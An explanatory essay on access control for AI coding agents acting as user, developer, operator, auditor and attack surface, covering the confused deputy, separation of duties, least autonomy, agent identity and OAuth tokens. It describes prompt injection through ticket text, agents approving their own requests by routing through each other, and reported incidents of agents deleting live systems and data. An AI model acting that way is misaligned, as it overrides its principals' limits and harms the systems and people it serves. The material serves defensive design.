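# Permission models for AI systems that act as user, developer, operator, attack surface and auditor

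## Five roles for one AI system, and the access-control ideas behind them

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or run what. A permission model is a set of rules that defines which people and programs the system recognises, what each may do, and who may change the rules. Most permission models were developed in organisations where one person wrote the software and someone else ran it or audited the accounts, so they assign permissions by job. An AI agent (a language model that can act through connected tools) fits this scheme badly because it can do several of those jobs within one task.

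Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that the checkout page sometimes charges twice, and an employee asks the company's coding assistant to fix it. The assistant acts as a *user* when it opens the ticket and looks up the affected order in the payment service on the employee's behalf. It acts as a *developer* when it finds the fault and changes the code, and as an *operator* when it deploys the new version to the company's servers. Afterwards it acts as an *auditor* when it checks the change for mistakes and searches the server logs for further double charges.

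The assistant's fifth role, attack surface, began before the others, when it read a ticket that a customer had written and other strangers may have commented on. Security engineers use *attack surface* for the places where an outsider can put something into a system, and the assistant is such a place whenever it reads text that strangers can edit. This role is a condition rather than a job someone assigns, and the assistant can be in it while holding any of the other roles. Even the logs it searches as an auditor may contain words that a customer typed into a form.

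### Coding agents that already combine the roles

Current products can already do everything in the example. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lists user tasks such as updating tickets in the tracker Jira and pulling data from the chat service Slack. As a developer, the agent writes code across several files and opens pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they enter the shared code. A person can also give it server logs and ask for a message if anything looks odd, or have it review changed files for security problems. The operator role appears only in the name of a sample workflow, `/deploy-staging`, that a team might write for itself (staging is the test copy of a live service). Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* also lists a plugin that has Claude check the code it has just written for security holes and fix them "in the same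 session", and a feature that forwards monitoring events to the agent so that it can react while the person is away.

The code-hosting service GitHub offers a similar agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can take an issue (GitHub's term for a ticket) from the backlog, change the code, and run tests in its own temporary environment. It can also start automatically when somebody opens an issue. A companion tool, Copilot code review, gives a "second opinion" on the agent's code, and GitHub warns that people can hide messages in the issues the agent reads. The product therefore includes the user, developer, auditor and attack surface roles, but GitHub deliberately leaves out most of the operator role. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and by default automated workflows don't run on its changes until a person with write access has reviewed the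 code and clicked a button.

Product pages show that a vendor offers a function, but not that customers use it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a 2026 guide from a nonprofit security foundation, offers evidence closer to actual practice. It reports that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance switched on, so the agent works with the developer's full permissions and hardly any supervision, but it doesn't give a figure. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) counts five widely used agents that read and write files on the developer's machine, run shell commands there and start further agents to work in parallel. Its title refers to a processor's most privileged mode, which operating systems reserve for their own core.

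### Principals, authority, grants and tokens

Describing what such an assistant may do requires terms for the parties and for what passes between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a November survey of the research, provides terms that suit the bug fix well.

A *principal* is a person, service or AI agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability", the name in the record when something goes wrong. A principal is different from a role. The coding assistant may hold all five roles under one account, in which case the company's systems treat it as one principal. The company may also run the same model as two principals, with one account for writing code and another for reviewing it. Zhou and Zhang note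 that tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and permissions.

*Authority* is everything a principal may access and every effect it may produce. A *permission* is one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as reading order records. The employee who asked for the bug fix has authority over the checkout page, but also over unrelated things such as email and holiday requests. A *grant* gives the agent part of that authority for a task, under stated conditions and within the limits of the organisation's policy. For example, the employee might let the assistant change the checkout code but not the payment settings. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive action or widens the grant. The employee gives an approval when they look at the finished change and confirm that it may go live.

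The assistant's technical abilities do not determine its permissions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions a policy allows it, and ask for a new decision at each trust boundary, the point where data or control passes from one party to another. For example, permission to read the customer's order does not include permission to send it to an outside debugging service.

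Software commonly carries a grant from one place to another in a *token*, a digital credential that a program presents with its request. A *scoped token* works only for named operations, usually at one service and for a limited time. Saltzer and Schroeder described an ancestor of it, the capability, as "an unforgeable ticket" that gives whoever presents it access to the object named on it. Some token formats let a holder pass on a narrower token but never a wider one.

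That last property matters because the assistant may delegate part of its work, say to a second agent that writes tests and calls a cloud service to run them. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of principals through which authority passes, from the employee to the assistant and onwards. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task means assigning responsibility and authority, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work. An agent framework that only divides up the work does not assign any of these.

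### Least privilege and complete mediation

The ideas for limiting authority are much older than AI agents. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for computers shared by many people is *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level. Least privilege limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from abuse, and it leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone misuses a privilege.

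*Complete mediation* is the principle that the system must check every access to every object, during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. This requires a dependable way to identify where each request came from. The principle also gives designers a reason to distrust the common shortcut of checking once and remembering the answer. Suppose a clerk opens a file in the morning, and at noon its owner realises that it holds sensitive data and withdraws the clerk's access. If the system checks only when the file is opened, the clerk can go on reading all afternoon. But Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that cutting someone off in the middle of a job can seriously harm the work.

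For AI agents, a *permission checker* does this checking. It is a rule set or model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. Its *miss rate* is the share of unauthorized or dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of authorized, harmless actions it stops. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

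### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still go wrong if a program uses its valid authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler kept statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

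The compiler was allowed to overwrite that file, although the customer was not. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's design: it "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. A program with valid authority is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

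The obvious repairs work badly. The compiler could have refused every file name in the system directory, but some people had good reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but then somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Tymshare eventually added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the ticket would both identify the file and carry the right to write to it. A customer without access to the billing file would have no ticket for it. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a system on capabilities, so he was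 not a neutral judge of this solution, but his account of the problem does not depend on it.

The coding assistant is vulnerable to the same fault. It works for the employee, it may also hold the company's deployment credentials, and the customer who wrote the ticket can influence what it does next.

### Job roles and separation of duties

In Hardy's story one program held too much at once. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, approached the same kind of problem from the side of the organisation. They had banks, hospitals and civilian agencies in mind, where the institution owns the data and the staff merely use it. Under the usual scheme of the time, discretionary access control, a user with access to a file could pass that access on to others. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed to attach permissions to job roles instead. A doctor may prescribe medicine and a pharmacist may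 dispense it, and the doctor cannot pass the right to prescribe on to a nurse. (A job role in this sense is a position in an organisation with its own set of permissions, which is narrower than the five roles of an AI system.)

Their model has three rules. Let *s* be a person or program and *t* a transaction, which is a procedure together with the data it works on. Write AR(*s*) for the job role that *s* is currently using, RA(*s*) for the job roles that *s* is allowed to take on, and TA(*r*) for the transactions that job role *r* allows. Then:

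- *s* can execute *t* only if AR(*s*) is not empty, so nobody acts outside a job role;
- AR(*s*) must lie within RA(*s*), so nobody acts in a job role they do not have;
- *s* can execute *t* only if *t* belongs to TA(AR(*s*)).

The "only if" allows further restrictions. For example, a trainee supervisor who has the job role may be limited to some of its transactions. The definition of a transaction also matters, because a bank teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor correcting one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. They differ in the procedure each may run. Giving an agent general permission to run shell commands and edit files removes this distinction.

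Job roles also let an organisation enforce *separation of duties*, the rule that no single principal may complete a sensitive process alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the rule to accounting. In the standard example, whoever initiates a payment must not also authorize it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a static and a dynamic version. In the static version, nobody who can initiate payments can ever authorize one, and an administrator can verify this from the list of job roles. They thought this too rigid for many businesses. The dynamic version lets the same person do both, but never for the same payment, so the system has to check who is acting as well as their job role. Both versions assume that two names belong to two people, who would have to conspire to get around the rule. That assumption is no longer safe when one model can act under both names.

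### Prompt injection

In *prompt injection*, an AI system follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. In the bug-fix example, an attacker adds a few lines to the ticket that are addressed to the assistant and unrelated to the double charges. When the employee asks the assistant to fix the bug, it reads the ticket to find out what the bug is and carries out the added lines too. The employee's request is legitimate, and the attacker doesn't need an account on the company's systems, only a place to write that the assistant will later read. OWASP lists many such places, including pull-request comments, the README files that introduce a project, error messages, release notes for other people's software, and web pages.

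The weakness is that a single language model takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, tool results and any files it opens, and "cannot tell them apart", according to *Ring-0 by Default*. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) claims more cautiously that agents cannot *reliably* distinguish a developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in untrusted content. Even occasional mistakes are enough to cause trouble, since an attacker can keep trying until the model makes one.

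An assistant that acts on such text is a confused deputy, the term OWASP uses for review bots that run automatically on outsiders' pull requests with access to an organisation's secrets. The AI version is worse than the original because the attacker can influence more. Tymshare's customer could influence only a file's name, and the compiler's code determined what happened to it, whereas a line in a ticket can propose any action for which the assistant has a tool. Ordinary permissions help only partly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that a fixed list of allowed actions does not distinguish an action the developer requested from the same action triggered by malicious text. Least privilege still limits what the attacker can get. Vendors also add their own defences. GitHub, for example, filters hidden characters out of issues and comments before its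 agent reads them.

### What the older ideas took for granted

The older ideas assume that people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected the transactions of a job role to "remain relatively constant or change slowly over time", which leaves the administrator with the manageable task of moving people in and out of roles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where both of them worked, gives the same reason in its FAQ *Role Based Access Control*, which says that users and permissions may change rapidly while roles are "relatively stable". The assumption was reasonable for human organisations, and role-based access control became an American industry standard in 2004. But the coding assistant moves from user to developer to operator within one task, without anyone reassigning it.

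Their authors also assumed that a program's actions could be read from its code. Someone could have found every situation in which Tymshare's compiler wrote a file, though the work would have been tedious. Zhou and Zhang contrast agents, which work out their steps as they go, with conventional distributed systems, in which programmers specify in advance which component calls which. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, with each result informing the next step. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because when the employee grants access, neither the employee nor the assistant knows which files the fix will touch. The grant has to let the assistant find out which files it needs while still limiting what it may do next.

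Conventional access control also relied on keeping instructions and data separate. A conventional ticket system only stores and displays a customer's complaint, and if it ever ran part of the text as a command, programmers would treat that as a bug. An agent, however, has to use the complaint to decide what to fix. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source that may authorize one. The assistant can learn from a ticket that customers pay twice when they press the button twice. But if the ticket also includes a statement that the head of payments has approved an immediate release, the assistant knows only that someone made that claim.

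## Finding where the roles conflict

Before the company can limit its coding assistant, someone has to list what the assistant can already do in each role and look for combinations that cause harm. The bug fix is an easy place to start, since it took the assistant through all five roles. A manager who reviewed the entries one at a time would probably approve them all.

### Listing what the system can do

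Tool descriptions are an unreliable guide to where the roles conflict, because nothing forces a description to match the code behind it. Language models still choose their tools by reading these descriptions. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found a mismatch in 10% to 13% of cases among tools built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The paper's own example is a weather tool that returns a forecast but also leaks a credentials file.

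Their program therefore builds the list from source code. It uses conventional program analysis to trace which data can reach which tool, and a language model only for what the code's structure leaves unclear. The model can raise the sensitivity label that fixed rules assign to a data channel, but it can't lower it. In 43 real agents, the program found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let someone run code, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists. They built working exploits for ten of their findings, so they haven't shown how easily an attacker could use most of the paths. The method also needs the source code, which the shop won't have for an outside payment service.

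Tools that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. In another example from Santra and colleagues, one tool keeps a secret key in shared memory, the next copies that memory to a log, and a third uploads the log to a debugging service. Each tool works as intended, but together they send the key to a company that never needed it.

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is among skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Among 13,598 skills that had each passed the security review of the marketplace ClawHub, they found 612 chains in which the output of one skill could lead the agent to misuse another. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked in tests across three agent frameworks and three language models. The agents checked whether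 they could call each skill, but not whether the skills were safe together. A separate scanner rated every skill safe in only 13.7% of the chains, so closer inspection of single skills might have raised some suspicion about most of the chains, but it would not have revealed which skills to keep apart.

### Four conflicts in the bug fix

Five roles make ten possible pairs. The four below matter most in the bug fix, and each breaks an assumption behind ordinary access control.

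| Roles held together | In the bug fix | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| User and attack surface | The assistant reads a stranger's ticket while it can look up orders in the employee's name | A request in a user's name reflects what that user wants |
| Developer and auditor | It reviews the change it wrote | The reviewer is independent of the author |
| Developer and operator | It puts its own change on the live servers | Someone else stands between writing code and running it |
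| Operator and auditor | It deploys the change, then reports from the logs whether the change worked | Whoever runs a system does not control the evidence about it |

**User and attack surface.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, illustrates the conflict between these roles with an invented company. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker takes every step through the agent's own account, the logs look normal and staff notice late.

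**Developer and auditor.** GitHub bars its agent from approving its own pull request, but this would mean little if the employee who asked for the change could approve it instead. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of how coding platforms assign responsibility, reports that GitHub blocks this too. The study also found an "agent merge" option in GitHub's Copilot app that none of the archived documentation explains. Having a second agent review the change may not help. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

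**Developer and operator.** Combining these roles has already caused trouble in practice. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report on two incidents at Amazon's cloud business, one of them a 13-hour outage. According to the newspaper, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require. Amazon replied that the engineer in the outage had "broader permissions than expected" and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Its statement, quoted by TechTarget, neither confirmed nor denied that the coding tool Kiro had deleted a live system. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to the live environment.

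A coding agent deleted much of the previous three months' data at PocketOS, whose customers are mostly car rental companies. The last usable backup was three months old. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Crane, speaking for PocketOS, said the company had created the agent's token only to add and remove web domains, and that its hosting provider, Railway, gave no warning that it could also delete production data. An accurate list of the token's permissions would have revealed this before the agent used it.

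*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents in which a company can remove the conflict by assigning building and running to different agents. The builder cannot run the finished program, and the runner cannot change it. Many operating systems have a similar rule that a block of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. Companies can also use L3M without separating the roles.

**Operator and auditor.** In another invented case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives an agent write access across its file systems to install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The guidance recommends isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs. That would protect the shop's records, but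 the assistant would still choose which log entries to mention when it reports on its own deployment.

### NCC Group's models as threat actors

Before coding agents became common, nccdavid (2024) of the security consultancy NCC Group argued in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that a machine-learning model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same application. A model is an asset because attackers may want its weights, its computing power or the secrets in its prompt. It is a control when other parts of the system rely on its judgement, as when a model halts factory production if it detects a danger to life. It is a potential threat actor because anyone who can feed it text may be able to influence what it does.

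The last of these gave the method its name, Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA). A designer using MATA treats the model as if an attacker already controlled it, and gives it only the access they would allow an attacker. Ordinary software around the model enforces the end user's access limits, since the model cannot reliably enforce them itself. The factory can keep its model, but it needs fixed checks that stop the machines when known dangers arise.

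MATA handles the conflict between user and attack surface well. But applied strictly to the bug fix, it would bar the assistant from deploying anything, because the assistant has read a stranger's ticket and a company wouldn't give a stranger its deployment credentials. nccdavid recognized this problem in 2024, writing that a fully isolated model was of limited use and that the pattern was unlikely to last. The method also concentrates on attackers who reach a model through the data it reads, so it helps less when one agent's approval gives another agent access.

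### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, July 2026) starts from that situation and names two ways in which an agent's influence can exceed its own permissions. In *gatekeeping*, an agent approves access that it does not hold itself. Suppose the shop runs a second copy of its assistant, under a separate account, to review changes. The reviewer has no permission to deploy, but its approval allows the coding agent to do so. In *composition*, what an agent can bring about depends partly on the actions of other agents it can influence. While least privilege concerns what one identity can access, least autonomy concerns the authority that can arise when that identity's permissions combine with those of the agents it influences.

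#### Measuring the distance between two actions

Parisel first arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments below it and individual resources at the ends. To compare two actions, one finds the nearest point in the tree that lies above both of their resources and counts its depth *D*, where the root has depth 0. The distance between actions *a* and *b* is

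d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where *F* is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. If the two resources have only the company as a whole in common, *D* is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. Each further level they share divides it by four. Parisel calls the result a *blast radius*, because permissions that lie far apart in the tree would let one mistake or break-in affect unrelated parts of the company. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) had already used a tree in this way to score accounts in Microsoft's cloud by their two most distant permissions.

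The multiplier depends on labels that the company attaches to points in the tree. The labels record whether confidentiality or integrity (protection against tampering) is at stake, and whether the point involves approving access or having it. A resource inherits the labels above it, and a pair of actions takes the larger of the two actions' multipliers. Sensitivity never outweighs position, because the multiplier can at most double a distance, while one level in the tree changes it by a factor of four.

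Suppose the shop's tree has Engineering and Finance at depth 1, and Engineering divides into Code and Servers at depth 2. The assistant is allowed to change the checkout code (multiplier 1.20) and replace the version on the live server (multiplier 1.75). Engineering is the nearest point above both, so *D* is 1 and the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. If the assistant could also change payment settings in Finance (multiplier 1.75), the distance from the checkout code to those settings would be 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, four times as large.

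Two actions on the same resource always have a distance of zero, even when one reads a firewall log and the other deletes it. Parisel lists this among the model's limitations. The distance therefore can't be used to detect the most direct conflict between operator and auditor.

#### The influence graph

The next step moves from actions to agents. Parisel draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if two conditions hold:

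- *The agents can meet.* Either *U* can write to something that *V* can read, or the two can exchange messages directly.
- *Their influence potential is at least θ*, a threshold that the company's security staff choose. For agents that meet through a shared resource, the potential is the greatest distance between anything *U* may write and anything *V* may read.

For agents that exchange messages, Parisel uses the greatest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. Influence counts in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer. An arrow therefore means that influence is possible and that the agents' permissions are far apart, but not that any data has passed between them.

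An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A system meets Parisel's standard of least autonomy if no agent's set contains two actions farther apart than a fixed budget, the company has explicitly permitted every arrow, and no pair of agents fails the collusion test.

#### The collusion test

Collusion in this theory requires no intent and no secret agreement. It is a property of how the company has distributed permissions. Two different agents *U* and *V* fail the test in any of these cases:

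- *Authorization composition*: *U* can approve access that *V* would use, and *U* can also influence *V*.
- *Decision manipulation*: *U* can approve access that *V* would use, and *V* can influence *U*.
- *Cross-domain composition*: *U* can influence *V*, and their effective autonomy reaches two areas that company policy requires to stay apart.

The shop's coding agent and reviewer are candidates for decision manipulation, since the reviewer reads the pull request before approving it. But every reviewer has to read the author's work, so which reviews the test flags depends on the threshold θ. With θ at 0.21875, if the coding agent can write only within Code and the reviewer can read only there, the potential is at most 1.20 × 1/32 = 0.0375 and no arrow appears. If the reviewer can also read from the live server, the potential rises to 0.21875, which meets the threshold, and the pair fails.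 The simplest fix is to narrow what the reviewer can read, but a reviewer who cannot see the live system may miss faults that appear only there.

#### Parisel's own example

The paper tests the theory on an invented company with ten agents, a threshold θ of 0.21875 and a budget of 0.5. The agents form six separate cases.

| Agents | Influence potential | Greatest distance within reach | Finding |
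|---|---|---|---|
| One writes audit evidence and reads legal records | None | 0.875 | Over budget |
| One writes a feed of financial rates, another reads a code-signing key | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | Influence only |
| One writes a corporate audit package, another reads proof of how software was built | 0.875 | 0.875 | Influence, and over budget |
| One handles wire transfers and authorizes a software release for another | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | Authorization composition |
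| One requests a release, another decides on it | 0.21875 | 0.21875 | Decision manipulation |
| One reads a compliance bulletin | None | 0 | Clean |

In both collusion cases each agent stays well within its budget, so reviewing them one at a time would pass them all. This is Parisel's main argument for examining the agents together. But both cases sit exactly on the threshold, θ. If the company set θ to 0.22 instead, their arrows and both findings would disappear, even though no permissions had changed. Parisel presents θ as a policy choice and asks companies to record their reasons for it.

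The test also covers only pairs of distinct agents. If the shop let one account both write and approve the change, Parisel's method would report a separation-of-duties concern, not collusion. A company could therefore clear its collusion report by merging its two agents, which would make the underlying problem worse. The customer who wrote the ticket is not an agent and does not appear in the graph, so prompt injection from outside needs separate treatment.

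### Is least privilege insufficient?

Parisel opens the paper by claiming that least privilege is insufficient for AI agents, but concludes that the principle is necessary and that least autonomy complements ordinary access control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre places more emphasis on least privilege, calling strict adherence to it "critical", and the incidents at PocketOS and Amazon support that advice. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's data, and Amazon blamed overly broad permissions for its incident. Since neither company had applied least privilege, these incidents don't show that the principle is insufficient.

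The 612 skill chains are better evidence for Parisel, because each skill in them had passed review. Narrower permissions would still solve part of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent should not see all the skills of a dangerous chain at once, which applies least privilege task by task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines least privilege with a scope that "adjusts as the task evolves". *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes prohibiting dangerous combinations of permissions even where each permission is legitimate. Under such a rule, the assistant could not both read customers' orders and contact outside addresses in the same task.

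The remaining tasks need the dangerous combination. The assistant must read the ticket and change the code to fix the bug, and a reviewer needs both access to the author's work and the power to approve it. Removing either permission would make the task impossible, so least privilege cannot reduce the permissions further. Parisel is right in this narrower sense. Separation of duties is the traditional answer for a single pair, and the influence graph extends the idea to agents that affect one another through intermediaries.

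*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the same diagnosis as Parisel but proposes a different remedy. It keeps the existing permission model and adds a veto over the whole task, because the evidence for an action can go out of date while the permission stays valid. For example, the assistant might be allowed to deploy code based on tests that covered an earlier version. Parisel's graph would not show this problem because it doesn't represent time or the order of actions.

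No one yet knows whether least autonomy would help a real company. Parisel tested it only on the invented company and leaves open, for future work, how to set the threshold and budget and how many of the warnings would be worth acting on. Security staff would also have to supply the tree, the labels and a list of which approvals give access to which resources. Any gatekeeper missing from that list would also be missing from the results.

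## Identifying the system in each role and issuing limited tokens

A list of role conflicts is of little use if the company's systems cannot tell the roles apart. GitHub can bar the author of a change from approving it only because it can identify the author. So the company has to decide which account its coding assistant uses and what that account's credential allows.

### Whose name the assistant uses

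The quickest choice is to let the assistant use the employee's own login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two engineers at NIST, the US standards institute, says this has "quickly become a common pattern", based on public comments and talks with companies, but gives no count. Sometimes this happens without anyone deciding on it, because an agent that runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account can impersonate the developer and use everything the account can reach.

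When an agent acts with an employee's credentials, the logs attribute its actions to the employee. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a company blog post, describes an agent that exports a customer list at two in the morning, following instructions on a web page. The security log records a legitimate export by a legitimate employee and has no field to show that a program ran it unattended. In the bug fix, the records would likewise show that the employee looked up the order, changed the code and deployed it. If the double charges then got worse, nobody could tell from those records what the employee had actually done.

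Borrowed logins also defeat separation of duties. If two employees lend the assistant their logins, it can write a change under one name and approve it under the other, and the code-hosting service will record that two people were involved.

A *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person, at least shows that no human typed the command. But companies often reuse one account for several programs. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team that puts a procurement assistant on an existing service account with broad purchasing rights because the deadline is close. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the assistant's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered bank details for suppliers. The team had named no sponsor for the assistant, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. The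 shop could easily make the same mistake by giving its assistant the account that already runs the nightly backups. The log would then show that a program acted, but not which one or for whom. The shop also couldn't separate the roles, because one account would hold every permission that any of those programs needs. A rule against approving one's own change would block all automated review unless someone exempted the account.

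The remaining choice is to give the assistant its own identity and link it to the person it acts for. NIST recommends this, with a separate identifier, credentials and permissions for each agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a framework from two Huawei researchers, makes it a requirement. Under the framework, an agent should never impersonate a person and should work only when a person has delegated something to it. The log can then record that the assistant changed the checkout code on the employee's behalf. The company can also run the same model under several identities, one that writes code, one that reviews it and one that deploys it. This makes each role a principal, so ordinary access rules apply to it, but it doesn't make the reviewing copy's judgement independent.

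A company can make this choice separately for each service an agent uses. In the design Stevens (2026) describes in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, the agent makes one query in the employee's name and reads a data warehouse in its own, while a backend program sends any email after somebody has approved it. The shop's assistant could similarly look up the customer's order in the employee's name, which keeps it within what that employee may see. It could search the server logs under its own name, since it might do that job for the whole team.

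An agent also needs a way to prove its identity. A password in a configuration file proves only that someone has read the file. SPIFFE, a framework that NIST recommends for companies, issues running programs cryptographic identities that can expire when a short-lived agent shuts down. This works only if the company controls the agent. A shop has little or no control over its customers' agents, and it may not notice an agent that logs in with a customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is at an early stage of work on credentials for such agents. Governments also have trouble identifying agents internally. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies.

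### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed a project on exactly these choices. They work at or with NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It has five areas of interest:

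- telling agents apart from people;
- granting and enforcing their permissions;
- linking each agent to the person who delegated to it;
- recording actions under the agent's own identity;
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that a policy can take this into account.

One of three suggested use cases is developing and deploying software, which covers the shop's assistant. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

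Most of the paper consists of questions. NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware. It also asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment, how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions, and how an agent might convey what it intends to do. Another question is how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result, even if the user had access to every source.

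The comment period closed on 2 April. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference announcement by one of the paper's authors. The project's NCCoE web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the responses ("SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the concept paper's "AI"). According to the page, the centre will publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis, without fixed comment periods.

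Some guidance has come out since. The August blog post lists bad habits that companies should drop, based on the comments. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series in October. The demonstration had not yet appeared; Galluzzo's announcement for a talk on 10 November still described the project as "planned".

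### How OAuth hands over part of a person's authority

Most of the proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to a service without sharing their password. In the bug fix, the employee is what OAuth calls the *resource owner*, the assistant is the *client*, the payment service is the *resource server*, and the company's login system can be the *authorization server*, which issues the tokens.

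The Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools uses a version of OAuth in which the client can find out at run time where to get a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the relevant part of the specification, sets out the procedure. Applied to the customer's order, it goes like this:

1. The assistant asks the payment service for the order without a token. The service refuses. Its reply says where to find its authorization details, and should also list the *scopes* the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `orders:read`.
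2. The assistant looks up which authorization server issues tokens for the payment service and identifies itself there.
3. The assistant generates a secret and opens a browser page at the authorization server. The request contains a value derived from the secret, the address of the payment service and the scopes the assistant wants.
4. The employee sees the request in the browser and agrees to it.
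5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a code. If the reply also names the server that issued the code, the assistant checks that this is the server it chose.
6. The assistant sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not do this.
7. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the payment service checks it every time.

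The assistant never receives the employee's password, and the token allows only what the employee agreed to in step 4. This is much better than a borrowed login, but a service that receives the token may still log only the employee, not the assistant, which is Darinor's complaint.

### Naming both the person and the agent

One remedy is *token exchange*, published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. The assistant presents one token for the employee and another for itself, and the authorization server returns a new token that identifies the delegating employee in the `sub` (subject) field and the assistant acting for them in the `act` (actor) field. Darinor writes, again without a figure, that most companies' agent software has never used token exchange.

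For the code change in the bug fix, the token might contain the following.

| Part of the token | Content |
|---|---|
| Person (subject) | The employee who asked for the fix |
| Agent (actor) | The coding assistant, under its identity for writing code |
| Service (audience) | The code-hosting service |
| Operations (scope) | Read the shop's code, create a branch, open a pull request |
| Expiry | One hour after issue |

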